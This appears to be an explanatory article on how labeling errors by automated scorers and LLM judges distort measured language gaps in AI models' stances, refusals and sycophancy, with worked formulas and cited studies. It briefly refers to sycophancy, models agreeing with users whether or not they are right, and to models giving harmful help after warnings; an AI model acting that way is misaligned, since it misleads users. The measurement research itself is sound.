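# Language-dependent error in automated stance scoring of AI models

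## How a model's stance is measured in several languages

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions in dozens of languages and may not take the same position in each. An answer's stance is the position it takes on a claim or request, such as agree, neutral, disagree or refuse. To test whether a model's stance varies by language, researchers ask it the same questions in several languages, sort the answers by stance, and compare how often each stance occurs. The difference between two languages in the rate of a stance is the language gap. These studies easily produce thousands of answers, so a second program, called the scorer, usually sorts them.

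If a scorer makes more mistakes in Swahili than in English, or makes them in a different direction, the study can report a language gap that does not exist, miss a real one, or get its sign wrong.

Several questions in AI alignment, the study of whether AI systems behave as people intend, depend on such measurements. One is whether a model leans left or right to the same degree in every language. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025) found few differences among English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Another is whether sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right, varies by language. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad, 2026) counted how often models endorsed an opinion in each of six languages. A third is whether a model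 that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in Telugu or Japanese. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how government AI safety institutes tested this in ten languages.

### From a claim to a language gap

To find out whether a model favours higher petrol taxes more in English than in Swahili, a team might write the claim "The government should raise the tax on petrol" and ask the model in each language whether it agrees. The claim's relevance depends on place, because petrol taxes are disputed in some countries and not in others. Weeber and colleagues took their 239 statements from European voting advice applications, which are questionnaires that match voters with parties. They kept to languages spoken in Western Europe partly because the statements might not fit politics elsewhere. What a safety prompt tests can also depend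 on local law. When Canada's institute reviewed Cantonese answers for the joint exercise, it found that a prompt involving T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for a copyright violation, because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

Next the team translates the claim. If the translation of "should" is closer to "must", the model responds to a stronger claim in Swahili than in English. Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, ran 4,900 English sentence openings about social groups ("A [group] is known for...") through Google Translate. Native Swahili speakers then found errors in grammar, tense and vocabulary throughout the set. For example, Google Translate rendered "Sikh" as "Msikh", where a Swahili speaker would write "Mkalasinga".

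Even a faultless translation changes a prompt's wording, and wording alone can change a model's stance. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), every tested model changed its stance at least once under simple paraphrase, and a Mistral model reversed its stance in 11 cases. A single change of stance between English and Swahili is therefore weak evidence that the language caused it. To account for this, Weeber and colleagues first tested 15 models on reworded prompts and compared languages only for the six that passed at least half of the robustness tests.

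A model's answers vary from run to run, so a team either collects many of them (Weeber and colleagues collected 30 for each wording) or reduces the randomness, as Zhang and colleagues did. Some answers contain no usable stance. In the joint exercise, the models mixed languages within an answer in every language except English and French, and one Telugu answer about a man's family switched to an English passage about the actress Reese Witherspoon.

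Translated back, the Swahili answer on petrol might read, "Dearer petrol hurts people who depend on their cars, but the tax is a reasonable way to cut pollution." The scorer has to give this answer one label. It may be a trained classifier, like the multilingual one in *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025), or an LLM judge, a language model working from written instructions. Most people would probably label the answer "agree", but a scorer could easily return "neutral" because of the first half. To find out how often this happens, the team has human raters label a sample of the same answers and uses their labels as the reference.

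Vij and colleagues report one such case. Asked whether one could run a DNA test on a lock of another person's hair, a model gave practical details along with some cautions. The LLM judge labeled the response acceptable because of the warning, while the human rater labeled it unacceptable because the detail seemed to endorse the act. Warnings followed by harmful help were the most common source of disagreement between judge and raters in the exercise. The institutes also observed that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi avoid direct rejection, which would seem impolite. A scorer that recognised only an explicit "I cannot help" would therefore undercount refusals in those languages.

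The reference labels used to check a scorer are also judgments, and the standard they set can vary between languages. Annotators in the joint exercise sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. *DimStance* (2026), a collection of stance ratings in five languages, used five native speakers per language but still cautions that people in different cultures may interpret the rating scales differently.

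The team then calculates the rate of agreement, which depends on whether off-topic answers are included. If 40 of 100 Swahili answers agree and 20 are off-topic, the rate is 40% with the off-topic answers and 50% without them. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that only 0.3–1.8% of answers were irrelevant in English, but that the rates were high in Persian for every model. Excluding those answers would therefore barely change the English figure but could change the Persian one considerably.

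Finally, researchers compare the scores across languages. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) reports each language's mean stance score with a 95% confidence interval, meant to capture sampling variability, or how far the mean might move if the researchers had drawn other answers. The interval does not cover systematic error. If a scorer misreads the same Swahili idiom every time, the mean shifts but the interval can stay just as narrow. Collecting more answers does not help, because systematic error would persist even in an infinitely large study, as the European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* points out.

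### Three possible causes of a measured gap

Suppose the scorer finds 55% agreement on the petrol question in English and 40% in Swahili. The model may behave differently in Swahili. The translation may have changed the prompt's meaning, so that the model answered a different question. Or the scorer may make different errors in Swahili, for instance by missing more of the answers that agree. Any of these could produce the gap alone or in combination. To tell them apart, researchers need bilingual readers to check the prompts, and reference labels in both languages to check the scorer. If those checks cannot account for the gap, the remaining explanation is that the model behaves differently in Swahili.

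Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts and none of the Swahili ones, and that 104 of the refusals concerned race or ethnicity. They interpret this as a difference in behaviour, with refusals tied to English wording, and describe it as entirely independent of translation quality. That seems too strong, because a mistranslated group name makes a different prompt, which may lack whatever triggered the refusal in English.

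Scorer error is also harder to rule out than it appears. The study used Claude Sonnet 4.5, with instructions in English, to label stereotypes, sentiment and similarity of meaning. The paper does not describe how it identified refusals, and a detector built on English refusal phrases would also find none in Swahili. One annotator agreed with the scorer on 95% of 200 outputs, but that check covered only similarity of meaning. The paper's interpretation may still be correct, but its evidence does not exclude the other two explanations.

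Zhang and colleagues tested the scorer on a separate set of human-labeled social media posts. It detected stress with an accuracy of 0.903 in English and 0.823 in a Swahili version produced by Google Translate. Nobody checked the translation, so translation errors may explain part of the drop. They infer that their main study may understate the differences between the languages. This would follow if the scorer's errors only added noise, but a scorer that misses most negative sentiment in Swahili, for example, can also create a difference between the languages.

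The joint exercise went further in separating the causes because it based its safety results on human labels wherever the raters and the LLM judge disagreed. The institutes attributed over 80% of the mismatches between evaluations of English and non-English responses to real differences in content and the rest to rater subjectivity, so labeling error was probably not the main cause there. However, the 80% figure does not show whether the content differed because the model behaved differently or because translation changed the meaning of the prompt.

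### Counting a scorer's errors

The table below uses invented numbers. A model gives 200 answers in each of two languages, and human raters find that 80 of the 200 agree with the claim in each language.

| Language and reference label | Scorer: agree | Scorer: not agree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language A, agree | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Language A, not agree | 12 | 108 | 120 |
| Language B, agree | 60 | 20 | 80 |
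| Language B, not agree | 0 | 120 | 120 |

Sensitivity is the share of answers with the stance that the scorer labels as having it. It is 72/80 (0.90) in language A and 60/80 (0.75) in language B. Specificity is the share of answers without the stance that the scorer labels as lacking it. It is 108/120 (0.90) in A and 120/120 (1.00) in B. The false positive rate is one minus specificity, or 0.10 in A and zero in B. The discrepancy rate is the share of all answers on which the scorer and raters differ. It is 20/200 (10%) in both languages.

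The true rate of agreement, from the reference labels, is 40% in both languages, so there is no language gap. The measured rate, from the scorer, is 84/200 = 42% in A and 60/200 = 30% in B, so the study would report a gap of 12 percentage points. A reader who saw only the two discrepancy rates would find nothing wrong, because a discrepancy rate gives the number of errors but not their direction.

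Epidemiologists have long faced the same problem when they compare diagnoses between groups. They call an error non-differential when its probability is the same in every group and differential when it is not. According to EFSA, non-differential error usually shrinks an estimated effect towards zero, which is called attenuation. Differential error can bias a comparison in either direction. In the simulations of *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19*, the bias changed direction when the researchers swapped the two groups' sensitivities. The error in the table is differential because both sensitivity and specificity depend on the language.

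Vij and colleagues found that the judge and the raters disagreed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin Chinese, and on 5% or less in four of the ten languages. In the same exercise, the share of acceptable responses in every language was within about 10 to 15% of the English result. The disagreement rate in Japanese was therefore larger than the safety gap the exercise was meant to measure.

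### Agreement corrected for chance

Many studies report a scorer's quality as kappa. The reason is that two raters who label at random still agree some of the time, and when nearly every answer is neutral they agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa, for two raters, removes this part:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed share of agreement, and Pe is the share expected by chance if each rater assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

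Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, construct two sets of 100 cases to show how kappa behaves. In the balanced set, two raters both choose "yes" in 40 cases and both choose "no" in 45. In the lopsided set, they both choose "yes" in 80 cases and both choose "no" in 5. They disagree on the remaining 15 cases in each set, so raw agreement is 85% in both.

In the balanced set, one rater chooses "yes" in 49% of cases and the other in 46%, so chance agreement is 0.49 × 0.46 + 0.51 × 0.54 = 0.50. The raters' actual agreement exceeds chance by 0.35 out of a possible 0.50, so kappa is 0.35/0.50 = 0.70. In the lopsided set, the raters choose "yes" in 90% and 85% of cases, which raises chance agreement to 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78. Their actual agreement exceeds chance by 0.07 out of a possible 0.22, so kappa is 0.07/0.22 = 0.32.

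The low figure carries information, even though statisticians call this result a paradox. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, recommend calculating agreement separately for each label, by dividing the number of cases where both raters chose it by the average number of times they used it. For "no" in the lopsided set, this is 5/12.5, or 40%. The raters agree well on the common label but badly on the rare one, which can't be seen from the overall 85%. This matters if the rare label is "refuse", because refusals are what the study is about.

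Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters. As Moons and Vandervieren (2025) explain in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, Po is the share of rater pairs that agree on an item, averaged over all items. Pe is the sum of the squared category shares, calculated from all raters' labels pooled together. Because Fleiss' kappa ignores differences between individual raters' habits, it is not quite an extension of Cohen's kappa, and Vanbelle and colleagues trace it to an older coefficient, Scott's pi. The practical difference is often small. On the lopsided set, the pooled method gives 0.31 and Cohen's gives 0.32.

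Comparing kappas between languages can mislead because kappa depends on how common each label is, which is also why it can be low when agreement is high. A scorer with sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 in both languages would get a kappa of 0.80 against the reference labels in a language where half the answers agree with the claim, but 0.59 in one where a tenth do.

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, in which six LLM judges labelled machine-translated responses. On Telugu responses to requests for advice and automated decisions, in areas such as finance, the judges' refusal labels matched 99.19% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a close relative of Fleiss' kappa, was 0.05. On Telugu responses to violent and other overtly harmful requests, the labels matched less often,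 96.24% of the time, but alpha was 0.92. The advice responses contained almost no refusals, so the judges could match nearly every time without showing that they could recognise a refusal. Vishnubhotla and colleagues advise reporting both raw agreement and alpha.

Two judges can produce similar overall rates while disagreeing on individual cases. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) had two LLM judges decide case by case whether a model had lost something by working across languages. Their overall rates were almost identical, at 19.8% and 20.5%, but they agreed on 81.3% of the cases, with a kappa of 0.419.

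### Why scorers replaced people, and why English came first

Human raters are slow and expensive, and Zhang and colleagues had 19,600 model outputs to label for stereotypes and sentiment, plus 9,800 pairs to compare for meaning, in two languages. Older automatic metrics had reduced the need for human annotation, but many compare an answer with a reference text, which works poorly for open-ended answers. LLM judges can work without a reference text. They also had good early results. In the 2023 study that gave the method its name, GPT-4 matched human judgments more than 80% of the time on a test in English, according to the survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026).

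The same judge can label answers in Swahili, and the labels look no different from those for English answers, so extending the scoring to other languages takes no extra work. Researchers are most tempted to do this where expert annotators are scarce, which is also where the labels are hardest to check. The survey found 650 papers in a large archive of language research that mention LLM judges, and 33 of them used the judges as evaluators in multilingual or low-resource settings. Most of these 33 relied on a single judge model, and the survey noted a tendency to overtrust its labels.

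A judge's good record in English is weak evidence that it scores accurately in other languages. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) notes that a judge's competence, calibration and cultural assumptions may all differ between languages. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) compared safety judges in four languages and found that the best judge in one was not necessarily the best in another. It also found that a model's score in a language on a multilingual knowledge test did not predict how well it judged safety in that language.

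## How labeling errors change a measured language gap

The effect of labeling errors on a measured language gap depends on which answers the scorer mislabels and how common the stance is. A scorer can be equally accurate in Swahili and English and still produce a gap where none exists, as the earlier table showed. It can also be less accurate in Swahili without changing the gap.

### The measured rate

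Some of the answers that a scorer labels "agree" really do agree, and the rest are mistakes. If p is the true rate, the correct labels make up sensitivity × p of all answers, and the mistakes make up the false positive rate × (1 − p). Together they give:

measured rate = sensitivity × p + false positive rate × (1 − p)

Because the false positive rate is one minus specificity, this is the same as:

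measured rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × p + false positive rate

For language A in that table, the formula gives 0.80 × 40% + 10% = 42%, which matches the count. The factor in brackets is how many points the measured rate rises when the true rate rises by one point. It is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for a scorer that labels every answer "agree", in which case the measured rate is 100% whatever the model answers.

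Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same formula and use it to find the direction of the error. False positives raise the measured rate and missed answers lower it. The two cancel at only one true rate:

p = false positive rate / (false positive rate + 1 − sensitivity)

The measured rate is too high when the true rate is below a certain point, and too low when it is above that point. For a judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.70, the example Lee and colleagues use, the point is 75%.

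Rare stances usually lie below the balance point, so scorers tend to overcount them. Even a scorer with sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 would measure a true refusal rate of 2% as 6.8%. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, found this with older models. They had ChatGPT and two versions of Llama 2 label interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about their hopes for their children. Many of the themes were rare, and the models overcounted most of them. Human experts found secular aspirations about 1.2 times as often as religious ones, while ChatGPT found them about three times as often.

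Sensitivity and specificity are averages over easy and hard answers, and the mix of the two can differ between languages. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives every item its own error rates and shows that the formula still holds with suitably weighted averages. Suppose a scorer recognises 95% of explicit agreement and 60% of hedged agreement in every language. If 80% of the agreeing answers are explicit in English but only 40% in Japanese, its sensitivity is 0.88 in English and 0.74 in Japanese. Its errors are therefore differential, even though it recognises each kind of agreement equally well in both languages.

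### The measured gap

If sensitivity and specificity are the same in languages A and B, subtracting one measured rate from the other removes the false positive rate:

measured gap = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap

The gap shrinks but keeps its sign, provided the scorer does better than chance. If the error rates differ, two more terms appear. Here the gap is the rate in A minus the rate in B:

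measured gap = (sensitivity in A + specificity in A − 1) × true gap
\+ (sensitivity in A − sensitivity in B) × true rate in B
\+ (false positive rate in A − false positive rate in B) × (1 − true rate in B)

The following table applies the formulas to three invented cases.

| Case | Language | True rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attenuation | A | 40% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 38% |
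| Attenuation | B | 20% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 24% |
| False gap | A | 20% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 22% |
| False gap | B | 20% | 0.90 | 0.85 | 30% |
| Reversal | A | 30% | 0.75 | 0.95 | 26% |
| Reversal | B | 25% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 31.25% |

In the attenuation case, the factor is 0.80 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.70, so a true gap of 20 points is measured as 14. The higher rate is above this scorer's balance point of 33% and is measured too low, while the lower rate is below it and is measured too high.

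In the false-gap case, the model behaves identically in both languages, agreeing in 20% of its answers, and the scorer recognises agreement equally well in both. But the scorer wrongly labels 5% of the other answers "agree" in language A and 15% in language B. Because those other answers are 80% of the total, this 10-point difference in the false positive rate produces a gap of 8 points. A 10-point difference in sensitivity would have produced a gap of only 2 points, because it affects only the 20% of answers that agree. For a rare stance such as refusal, a difference in the false positive rate therefore distorts the measured gap far more than an equal difference in sensitivity.

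In the reversal case, agreement is 5 points more common in A, but the study would report that it is 5.25 points more common in B. The true gap, shrunk by labeling errors, contributes +3.5 points, the lower sensitivity in A contributes −5, and the lower false positive rate in A contributes −3.75. The scorer labels 89% of the answers correctly in A and 91.25% in B, so a reader would have no reason to suspect from its accuracy that the sign is wrong.

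Errors can also hide most of a real gap. In Yeom, Sok and colleagues' *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), one judge's errors would have cut the measured accuracy gap between English and Hindi questions from 19.8 points to 3.8.

### Three labels and average scores

With three labels, sensitivity and specificity no longer describe every possible mistake, since a scorer can confuse "disagree" with "neutral" or with "agree". A confusion matrix lists all the possibilities. Each column of this invented one shows how the scorer labels answers that have a given reference label:

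| Scorer's label | Reference: agree | Reference: neutral | Reference: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Neutral | 10% | 80% | 30% |
| Disagree | 0% | 10% | 70% |

This scorer often labels disagreement as neutral, as might happen in a language where people disagree politely. Each measured rate is the sum of the entries in its row, each multiplied by the true share of its column. If 40% of the answers agree, 20% are neutral and 40% disagree, the measured rate of agreement is 0.90 × 40% + 0.10 × 20% + 0 × 40% = 38%. The same calculation gives 32% neutral and 30% disagree.

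Many studies turn the labels into numbers and report an average. With +1 for agree, 0 for neutral and −1 for disagree, the true average here is zero but the measured average is +0.08, so a model with no leaning appears to lean towards agreement. In a language where the scorer recognised 90% of disagreement and called the other 10% neutral, its errors would balance and the measured average would be zero. Comparing the two languages would then show a gap of 0.08 caused by the scorer's errors.

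Equal errors in two languages are only sure to shrink a gap without creating one when there are two labels. Suppose the scorer has this three-label matrix in both languages, and the true rate of agreement is 40% in both. The remaining answers are 20% neutral and 40% disagree in the first language, and 40% neutral and 20% disagree in the second. The measured rates of agreement are then 38% and 40%. They differ because the scorer mistakes some neutral answers for agreement but never does this with disagreement, so its false positive rate for "agree" rises with the share of neutral answers.

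Scorers may also favour the middle of a scale. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with this bias, using 1,000 items and six grades from "strong reject" to "strong accept". The two middle grades grew from 550 items to about 633, and the two extreme grades shrank from 100 to 83. If a scorer had more of this bias in one language than in another, a model whose answers were equally strong in both would look more moderate in the first.

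A scorer can rank answers correctly within each language and still get a language's average score wrong. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that judges' scores shifted considerably with language, although their accuracy at picking the better of two answers stayed high and varied little. For example, adding one point to every Swahili score leaves the order of the Swahili answers unchanged but shifts the measured gap between Swahili and another language by one point.

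### The condition for an unbiased comparison

The cases above follow from a more general condition set out in *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026). The error on an answer is the scorer's label minus the reference label, where 1 means "agree" and 0 means anything else. A false positive is then +1, a missed answer −1 and a correct label 0. An analysis of the scorer's labels is unbiased only if the average error is zero at every value of the variables compared. In a comparison of English and Swahili, false positives and missed answers must cancel within each language. If the study also compares topics, they must cancel for every combination of language and topic. For example, a scorer can get the overall agreement rate right while overcounting agreement on taxes and undercounting it on immigration.

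The measured gap between two languages is correct if the average error is the same in both, even if that error is not zero. Equal error rates do not guarantee equal average errors. In the attenuation case, sensitivity and specificity were identical in both languages, but the average error was −2 points in A and +4 in B, so the measured gap was 6 points too small.

Yang and Wang illustrate the condition with a simulation of 10,000 patient records. In the simulation, a new drug raises the risk of a side effect, with a true logistic regression coefficient of 1.0. Three simulated annotators label which records mention the side effect.

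| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect (true value 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of cases among treated patients, 1% among others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of cases among treated patients, 30% among others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator gives the estimate closest to the true effect. The other two are about equally accurate, but their estimates err in opposite directions because they miss cases mostly in different groups. The same arithmetic would apply if the groups were languages instead of treatments.

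Yang and Wang then reanalysed two published studies, replacing the human labels with those of eight language models. The first study, a trial of a literacy programme in American schools, had found an effect of 0.44 using human graders' scores of pupils' essays. The models' scores gave effects between 0.19 and 0.35. The model that came closest to the human estimate had a correlation of 0.65 with the human scores, lower than the best model's 0.73. The second study had found that Russian state television credited officials with good economic news more often than it blamed them for bad news. Labels from two of the eight models reversed this result.

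Neither study compares languages, and the original labels in both are human judgments, made by crowd workers in the Russian case. But both studies show that labeling errors do correlate with the variable of interest in practice. Ashwin and colleagues also found this in the refugee interviews, where the models' errors varied with characteristics such as refugee status. In the experts' labels, refugees were more likely than their hosts to express low educational ambitions for their children. ChatGPT's labels made refugees appear less likely to do so, although that estimate was not statistically significant. High accuracy and high agreement between raters do not rule out such bias, as *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) also notes.

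### Why more answers do not help

In the false-gap case, the true gap is zero and the measured gap is 8 points. Larger samples make this false gap look more certain. With 100 answers per language, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 20 points, so a careful team would report no clear difference. With 1,000 answers, it runs from about 4 to 12, and the gap becomes statistically significant. With 10,000, it runs from about 7 to 9.

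Lee and colleagues ran simulations with 1,000 answers and a judge of sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.70. The 95% confidence intervals that treated every label as correct almost never contained the true rate, except at a few true rates near the balance point, where false positives and false negatives cancel out.

Ashwin and colleagues suggest that random mistakes are less serious because a large enough sample should still lead to the right conclusions. This holds for the existence and direction of a gap, but not for its size. In the attenuation case, the 20-point gap shrinks to 14 points whatever the sample size. Detecting the 14-point gap also takes about twice as many answers as detecting the 20-point gap with perfect labels.

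A bootstrap interval has the same limitation. A program builds one by repeatedly drawing a random sample from the existing scores, allowing repeats, and calculating the sample's mean. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of these means. A wrong score stays wrong in every sample that includes it. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that their bootstrap intervals reflect only the sampling of test items.

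The intervals in *Bias Beyond Borders* are of this kind. The study collected a DeepSeek model's responses in 32 languages to the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, which places people on an economic and a social axis. A classifier then gave each response a confidence for each of four labels, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The score is the confidence of the most likely label, multiplied by 10 for a strong label or 5 for a moderate one, and made negative for disagreement.

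This rule combines the strength of the model's agreement and the classifier's confidence into one score. A "strongly agree" with confidence 0.50 scores 5, the same as an "agree" with confidence 1.00. If the classifier is less confident in Zulu than in English, identical answers will score closer to zero in Zulu. The classifier also has no neutral label, so a response that weighs both sides has to count as agreement or disagreement. The paper does not name the classifier or report a check of its labels against human raters.

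The mean scores range from −2.49 in Portuguese to 2.62 in Zulu. In the study, negative means count as left-wing or libertarian and positive ones as right-wing or authoritarian. Mistaking a confident "agree" for a confident "disagree", or the reverse, moves one score by 10 points and the mean of the 62 answers by 10/62, or about 0.16. The English interval runs from −2.07 to −0.04, so a single such mistake could decide whether it includes zero. The Zulu interval starts at 1.88. By a rough calculation, correcting the labels would bring that lower end down to zero only if the classifier had mistaken confident disagreement for confident agreement in about 12 of the 62 answers and made no mistakes in the other direction.

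Twelve answers is a fifth of the total, which is a large share but a possible one. In the safety institutes' joint exercise, the judge and the raters disagreed about that often on the Japanese responses, although those errors may not all have gone in the same direction. Six languages have intervals entirely above zero: Zulu, Xhosa, Tsonga, Northern Sotho, Amharic and Thai. The model may really answer differently in these languages. But several of them have little text for training a classifier, and a classifier that tended to label answers "agree" when it interpreted them poorly could produce the same pattern.

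### Missing labels

So far the scorer has labeled every answer, but in practice an LLM judge sometimes refuses to deal with the content or returns text from which the program cannot extract a label. How often this happens can depend heavily on the language. In *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them*, Jangra and de Wynter (2026) had language models rate how well texts imitated a given style in ten languages. When the small model Llama 3.1 8B rated texts one at a time, 80% of its outputs in Bengali contained no usable score, compared with 4% in English. For some stronger judges, the share was close to zero.

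Missing labels can create a gap even if every label the scorer gives is correct. Suppose that 80 of 200 answers agree in English, and 80 of 200 in Swahili. The scorer labels all the English answers, so the measured rate is 40%, which is correct. In Swahili it gives no label to 40 of the 80 answers that agree, perhaps because they are hedged, and to 20 of the 120 that do not. Of the 140 labeled answers, 40 agree, so the measured rate is 29%, 11 points below the English rate. If the scorer had failed to label 30% of the answers that agree and 30% of those that do not, the Swahili rate would have stayed at 40% and only been less precise.

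Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, measured this effect in a study of names rather than languages. They had several programs infer the race of 19,998 North Carolina voters whose self-reported race was on record. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct for 89.3% of the voters it labeled, but it labeled only about half of the voters in the four main racial categories. It left 75% of Black voters and 18% of Hispanic voters unlabeled. A conventional program, pyethnicity, was correct for 94.1% when the researchers counted only its most confident labels, as many as Haiku had given, so Haiku's accuracy owed much to the voters it skipped.

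The skipped cases also distorted a comparison between groups. White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, but Haiku's labels overstated this difference by 6.0 years. Because the true labels were known, Pipal and colleagues could split the error exactly:

total error = (estimate from the scorer's labels − estimate from true labels for the same cases)
\+ (estimate from true labels for those cases − estimate from true labels for all cases)

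The upper line shows the effect of wrong labels and the lower line shows the effect of missing ones. Missing labels accounted for 4.4 of the 6.0 years. Haiku tended to answer "Unknown" for older Black voters, so the Black voters it did label were younger on average than Black voters as a whole. When the researchers filled the gaps with pyethnicity's labels, the error in the age difference almost disappeared. Filling the gaps did not fix a second comparison, of how many White and Black voters were registered Democrats, where wrong labels caused most of the error.

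Some studies avoid missing labels by assigning a default, but the default can be wrong. Yeom and colleagues had a judge score factual answers from 1 to 5 and counted both unreadable outputs and the middle score of 3 as "incorrect". Such outputs were most frequent when the model had been asked to respond in Hindi. In a sample that human reviewers also rated, the default was right for 32 of 41 answers with unreadable outputs but wrong for 10 of 13 with the middle score.

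A team that cannot recover the missing labels can calculate how much they could change the result. In the Swahili example, the agreement rate would be 20% if none of the 60 unlabeled answers agreed and 50% if all of them did. This range includes the English rate of 40%, so the available labels alone do not establish a language gap.

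## Choosing a scorer and the language it works in

A team can avoid some scorer errors before it collects any answers, through its choice of question format, scorer, scoring language and labels.

### Free answers or a forced choice

One-word answers are the easiest to score. In their main experiment, Weeber and colleagues told models to agree or disagree with each statement, and a program searched the answers for words of agreement or disagreement. The share of usable answers still depended on the language, ranging from 99.4% in English to 95.5% in German. After the researchers trained two of the models further on English party manifestos, the share fell to 96.3% in English and 86.5% in French. The researchers suggest that refusals, mixed answers and answers in the wrong language may have contributed.

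A more serious drawback is that people seldom ask a chatbot for a one-word answer. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) argue in *IssueBench* that multiple-choice questions bear little resemblance to real use. They built 2.49 million English prompts from real users' requests for writing help.

*Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) compares the stances models give in multiple-choice answers with those they take in writing. The study showed models posts by politicians, asked for their stance in five multiple-choice questions, and also had them write a reply and a comment. Gemma 3 12B gave the same stance in at least four of the five multiple-choice answers in 1,460 of 2,000 cases. In those cases, its reply took that stance only 59.8% of the time, and its comment 55.4%.

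Scorer error explains little of the disagreement between multiple-choice and free answers. Two annotators examined 30 cases in which the formats disagreed and found three wrong labels among the 60 free answers. Weak or qualified stances were much more common than these errors, and all five refusals were multiple-choice answers. The model itself behaved differently in the two formats, so a team that wants to know what users will read needs free answers.

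Free answers depend heavily on the wording of the request. For *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) collected about 74,000 texts from 11 models in 16 languages. Among the neutral texts, 88% of the variation in position was between texts that shared a model, language and topic and differed only in the prompt. One free answer per claim is therefore not enough.

In either format, a model may tend to agree with whatever it reads. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) poses each claim along with its reverse so that this tendency cancels out. The same design can remove part of the scorer's error. If the scorer has the same error rates on both versions of a claim, subtracting one measured rate from the other removes the false positive rate, as it does when comparing two languages with equal error rates.

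In the false-gap case above, the true rate was 20% in both languages, but the scorer measured 22% in language A and 30% in B. If the model also agreed with the reversed claim 20% of the time, the scorer would again measure 22% and 30%. The difference between the agreement rates for the claim and its reverse would then correctly be zero in both languages. If the model leans one way, scoring errors still shrink the measured difference, possibly more in one language than in the other.

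### A classifier or an LLM judge

*Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* used a trained classifier, mDeBERTa, to score 4,030 responses from 13 models to the Political Compass Test in Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto and Balochi. The classifier received each statement with the response and divided a total confidence of 1 among the four labels. A program then multiplied the winning label's confidence by 10 or 5, the same rule used in *Bias Beyond Borders*, so a "strongly disagree" with confidence 0.86 became −8.6. A cut-off turned this score back into one of the four labels, which the program entered on the Political Compass website to get the model's position.

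The score combines the strength of a stance with the classifier's confidence, so applying a cut-off can change the label. The classifier can choose a label with a confidence just above 0.25, which means a strong label can score anywhere from 2.5 to 10 and a moderate one from 1.25 to 5. Because these ranges overlap, no cut-off can always recover the label the classifier chose.

Suppose the cut-off is 5 and a model disagrees equally strongly in English and Balochi. The classifier chooses "strongly disagree" both times, with confidence 0.80 in English and 0.45 in Balochi. The scores are −8.0 and −4.5, so the Balochi response enters the test as a plain "disagree" and the model looks more moderate in Balochi. A team can avoid this by giving each label a fixed value, such as 2 for strong and 1 for moderate, and reporting confidence separately.

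The study found that GPT models moved from libertarian-left in English to authoritarian-left in the Pakistani languages. Lower confidence could explain a drift towards the centre, but it is less likely to explain a move across it. Either the responses differed in stance or the classifier mislabeled some of them. The paper's near-perfect kappas don't show which happened, because they measure agreement on translations and generated headlines, not stance labels. The paper warns that the classifier was trained largely on translated English data, which could affect how it scores disagreement in Urdu or Balochi. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the researchers trained the classifier further or used it as it was.

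The instructions to an LLM judge can define the strength of a stance by what the text contains. Weeber and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B as a judge in a smaller test with free-form answers. A text got a 1 if it was exclusively positive about a policy, a 2 if about 90% positive, and a 3 if neutral or balanced. Labels 4 and 5 were the negative counterparts, and refusals had their own label.

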